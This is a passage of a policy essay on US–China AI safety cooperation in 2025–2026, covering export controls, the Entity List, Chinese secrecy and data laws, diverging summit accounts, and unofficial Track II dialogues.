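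In January 2025 the Biden administration gave the weights of the most powerful closed models their own export control, numbered 4E091. The Trump administration said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule containing the control, and formally removed it on 19 November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Commerce Department can still require a single company to get a licence by writing to it, and in June 2026 the administration barred foreign nationals from using two Claude models.

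Export rules also apply inside the United States. If a company shares controlled technology with a Chinese employee on a work visa, the law treats it as an export to China. Even a conversation or a look at a whiteboard can count. Permanent US residents are exempt. This "deemed export" rule mostly affects chip designers today. If the Commerce Department added training methods to its control list, American labs could need licences to share those methods with many of their own researchers.

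The Entity List is a bigger obstacle. An American lab needs a licence to send a listed organisation almost anything the rules cover, even a private safety report with nothing sensitive in it. The United States listed SenseTime in 2019, Z.ai (then called Zhipu) in January 2025 and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a leading research institute, in March 2025. A lab that found a backdoor in an unlisted developer's model could warn the developer privately, but it might need a licence to give Z.ai the same warning. Publishing the warning would avoid the need for a licence but would also tell attackers about the backdoor.

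| What an American lab might do | Does it need an export licence? |
|---|---|
| Publish a paper, a test or a model's weights | no |
| Send a private safety report to an unlisted Chinese lab | usually not |
| Send the same report to a listed lab | usually |
| Let Chinese testers query a model online | usually not, unless the government has restricted that model |
| Send a Chinese lab the weights of a closed model | no specific control since November 2026, but the recipient or its plans may require one |
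| Explain how to design an advanced chip | yes |

These are general rules, and a lab with a doubtful case can ask the department for a written opinion first.

The US Commerce Department has eased its export rules to allow technical cooperation before. After it put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019, some American engineers stayed away from technical standards meetings because they weren't sure they could legally talk to Huawei's staff, who kept attending. The department exempted much of this work for Huawei in 2020 and for other listed organisations in 2022. A similar exemption for warnings about dangerous flaws in AI models would be narrow and give away very little.

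Treasury sanctions would be harder to work around, because they can bar Americans from nearly all dealings with a company. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Bessent has floated such sanctions against Chinese AI companies.

### Company rules and competition law

The labs' own rules are often stricter than the government's. OpenAI began blocking API access from China in July 2024. In September 2025 Anthropic also banned companies more than half owned by firms based in China, wherever they operate, so Alibaba's subsidiary in Singapore, for example, cannot become a customer. Anthropic did this partly because Chinese law could force such companies to share data with intelligence services.

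Competition law in both countries limits what rivals may agree to. Two labs that compare safety test results run little risk, because each remains free to sell what it likes. If they agree that neither will release a model until both have passed a certain test, they may be limiting competition, even if they mean well. The labs can reduce the risk by leaving prices, customers and launch dates out of their talks, and by deciding separately what to do about the results. In 2014 the US competition agencies said properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to break competition law. A warning about a backdoor in a model is much the same kind of information.

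### What China restricts

China has its own list of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. The list applies to joint work with foreigners as well as to sales and investments. In 2020 the government added several kinds of AI, including systems that recommend content to each user, which gave it a say over any sale of TikTok. A separate export control law covers dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses. Like the American rule on foreign staff, this law can apply when a Chinese citizen or organisation passes such technology to a foreigner, even if it never crosses a border.

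China's state secrets law, revised in 2024, covers scientific and technological matters that affect national security. Its counter-espionage law, revised in 2023, extends to documents and data that bear on national security but are not formally secret. Chinese labs constantly publish papers and weights, so these laws evidently leave room for open research. Private exchanges are riskier for the labs because officials have wide discretion over what counts as secret. For example, a researcher at the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory could not be sure in advance that it was legal to tell an American colleague which Chinese model came closest to helping with a biological weapon.

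Data rules particularly affect incident reports. A Chinese company generally needs a government security assessment before sending abroad, within a year, the personal data of more than a million people, or sensitive data, such as health records, on more than 10,000. If an AI agent copied two million patients' records from a Chinese hospital, the developer could describe what the agent did but would generally need the assessment before sending the files to an American lab. China's rules on security flaws also forbid people from giving details of an unpublished flaw to any foreign organisation except the product's maker. A Chinese researcher who found one in Claude's software could give the details to Anthropic but not to CAISI, the US government's testers.

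Since April 2025, the United States has similarly limited commercial deals that give Chinese-linked parties large amounts of Americans' health, financial or location data. Both countries' rules are a good reason to remove personal data from incident reports before sharing them.

China also appears to worry about losing AI know-how through people and company sales. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. Soon afterwards, The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports. *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (Harding, 2026) notes that China later blocked the American company Meta from buying Manus, a maker of AI agents, even though Manus had already moved from China to Singapore.

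Each government also suspects the other's products. Xiao reports that Alibaba banned its staff from using Claude after a Chinese government database listed what it called a backdoor in the product. The United States allowed some sales of Nvidia's H200 chips but required them to pass through the country for testing, which raised Chinese fears of tampering, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026). Harding writes that the US delegation to Beijing in May 2026 was told to throw away everything it was given there.

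### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The two governments first met to discuss AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. That November, President Biden and President Xi affirmed in Lima that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, and the governments held no second round of AI talks that year.

In Beijing in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to restart the talks. Bessent described a planned protocol on best practices to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", such as terrorists and criminals. China's foreign ministry confirmed only that the two governments would hold a dialogue, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Harding's list of the main outcomes from each side's official account of the summit does not include AI. Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*,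 calls the wider result "a mutually useful ambiguity" because each side could present the summit in its own way.

In July, Reuters reported that separate AI talks would take place before Xi's visit to Washington in September. The two sides discussed AI the weekend before the visit, but as part of trade negotiations, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). At the summit, they agreed to establish a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Their armed forces also promised to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible, according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

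The White House called the new forum the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and announced that both sides had agreed to use "super intelligence" as a term for AI (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). China's official list of outcomes uses only the terms "AI Dialogue" and "AI incidents". This could cause confusion, because specialists use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than any human. An official who took the word in that sense might think a break-in by an ordinary AI agent did not belong in the incident channel.

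On 10 November Bessent said the United States expected to use the dialogue to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

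Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi urged both countries to keep AI "always" under human control, but it does not mention military decisions or an agreement about them.

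| Summit in 2026 | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | a protocol to keep powerful models from non-state actors | a dialogue between the two governments |
| Washington, September | a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", to meet by November | an "AI Dialogue", to meet in November |
| Shenzhen, November | humans involved in military decisions that use AI | AI always under human control |

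Bessent also described the military agreement in two ways. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. The second version would allow the US Navy's Phalanx gun, which can detect and shoot down an incoming missile without a person approving each shot, but the first would seem to rule it out. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how the understanding will work. Until they do, it is weaker than the Lima statement, which concerned one clear decision and which both governments had confirmed.

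### New chip limits in the same week

A new US rule on chips took effect the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Chinese companies had been avoiding the limits on buying American chips by renting them in other countries' data centres. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if they know it will provide a large amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China. The rule also adds licence requirements for five countries that the US government considers likely smuggling routes, including Malaysia and Singapore.

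Morrison Foerster puts the limit at 12 million points on the Commerce Department's scale of processing performance. That is about 760 Nvidia H200 chips, shared among all of a data centre's Chinese customers. A few dozen chips can be enough to run even a model as large as Kimi K3, so a joint testing project could stay far below the limit if the data centre had few other Chinese customers. The rule restricts training large models much more than it restricts safety testing.

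The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the remote access rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Bessent, who runs the Treasury, also speaks for the United States in the AI dialogue. This overlap helps Washington keep its two policies consistent, but it makes it harder to persuade Chinese officials that safety has nothing to do with holding China back.

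### A lead, a pretext or a shared problem?

Bessent argues that a technological lead is America's best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. The strongest reason to agree is that a lead gives defenders time. If Chinese open-weight models match the hacking abilities of American models six months later, American companies have six months to find and fix the security holes those models could exploit. A Chinese promise could not replace that time. Kimmel, the former diplomat who polled experts on AI talks, points to a 2015 agreement in which both governments promised not to steal trade secrets by hacking. The agreement soon failed, partly because it depended on judging each side's intentions. Harding argues that the United States should refuse Chinese investment proposals, including those in AI, unless they are clearly safe.

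But a lead helps only if defenders use the time, and it does not prevent accidents with American models. It also looks threatening from Beijing. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), the analyst Lizzi Lee writes that Chinese officials first suspected that Anthropic's limited release of its Mythos model was hype or an excuse to deny China access. Then, she writes, they began to worry that American companies would develop powerful hacking tools, keep them from China and leave Chinese networks exposed. In the same forum, Paul Triolo suggests that Washington at least consider letting China use such models for defence. That would protect Chinese hospitals and power grids, but China could also use the models to find security flaws in American hospitals and grids.

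Many in China suspect that Americans use safety as a pretext for containment, and they have some evidence. Fudan University's researchers quote Bessent as saying in May that the United States could discuss AI with China because "we are in the lead", and that it would put American values into AI and "roll those out to the world". Amodei has called for both international pacing and continued chip restrictions. Trump initially suspected the opposite, dismissing fears of catastrophe as a "sick conspiracy" to help China, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

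The charge that the US is trying to contain China fits the chip rules better than it fits safety research. A company that only wanted to hold China back would have little reason to publish faults in its own models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025. The danger is real even if Americans may have selfish motives for raising it, and Xi himself has called for laws, monitoring and early warning to keep AI under control.

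The sharpest disagreement about the talks is over whether they should cover chips. Researchers at Fudan University call chips the most readily verifiable test of each side's sincerity. Sheehan, who proposed "AI safety in parallel" for the Carnegie Endowment, would keep chips out of the talks. If Chinese officials only want to trade safety promises for chips, Sheehan thinks the United States should walk away, because a government that treats safety as a concession will not do the work properly. Xiao, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, takes a middle position, asking both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue.

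Sheehan has the better argument about what to put on the agenda. A test for dangerous biological knowledge is useful to both countries whatever happens to chip sales, and tying the two together would let a trade dispute block it. But negotiators will still be thinking about chips even if they are off the agenda, particularly when the same officials handle both issues. Sheehan also accepts that parallel efforts may not be enough, in which case the two countries would need to adapt quickly.

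Xiao wants a joint technical working group that meets regularly to compare testing methods, release practices and incident reports. Xiao argues from an "expertise-authority gap", in which companies and universities know most about the risks but governments have the power to act. Xiao also criticises Beijing for not publishing its aims for the dialogue, which lets the United States set much of the agenda. Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026) gives only a general aim, which is that the foreign minister, Wang Yi, wants the two countries to discuss rules that could apply worldwide.

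Kimmel's poll gives a reason to start small. The seven former US officials in it thought that only two of the 12 proposed topics had a better than even chance of a productive official dialogue: nuclear risk and using AI to fix holes in open-source software. The six respondents who worked on AI safety or took part in unofficial talks were more optimistic about nearly every topic. The former officials have seen more negotiations fail, but they may underrate technical topics that earlier talks never covered. A working group on one or two subjects would take few resources and show which respondents were right.

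### What unofficial dialogues can do

Scientists, former officials and company researchers from the two countries also meet without representing their governments, in what diplomats call Track II dialogues. Kimmel cites Concordia AI's count of 12 such dialogues on AI between China and the West. One series, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, brings together leading scientists and produced the "red lines" agreed in Beijing in 2024.

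People at these meetings can test an idea before any government has to accept or reject it. In 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, arranged with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to place earthquake sensors near the Soviet nuclear test site. American scientists were working there two years before the official joint experiment. The scientists could not settle the governments' dispute over measuring explosions, and the Soviets later had the sensors switched off during tests, but their work showed that foreigners could work near the site.

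Unofficial dialogues can continue when official ones stop. China suspended several sets of official talks after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House, visited Taiwan in 2022. Unofficial dialogues can also include lab engineers, whom governments often lack. Participants can admit that they are unsure or disagree with their own government, though Chinese researchers may have less freedom to do so. No participant can promise that a government will act on what they agree.

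Xiao reports that American and Chinese researchers have fewer chances to meet, and wants them to join technical discussions without fearing trouble over future travel. Xiao suggests meeting online or in third countries. Meeting in a third country makes visas easier, but export rules still apply. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence helped host the 2024 meeting on red lines, and a year later the United States put it on the Entity List.

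Experts speak more frankly in closed sessions, but information disclosed only there is not published, so an American may need a licence to share it with someone from a listed institute. Organisers can avoid much of this legal problem by publishing the technical material first and using the closed session to discuss what it means.
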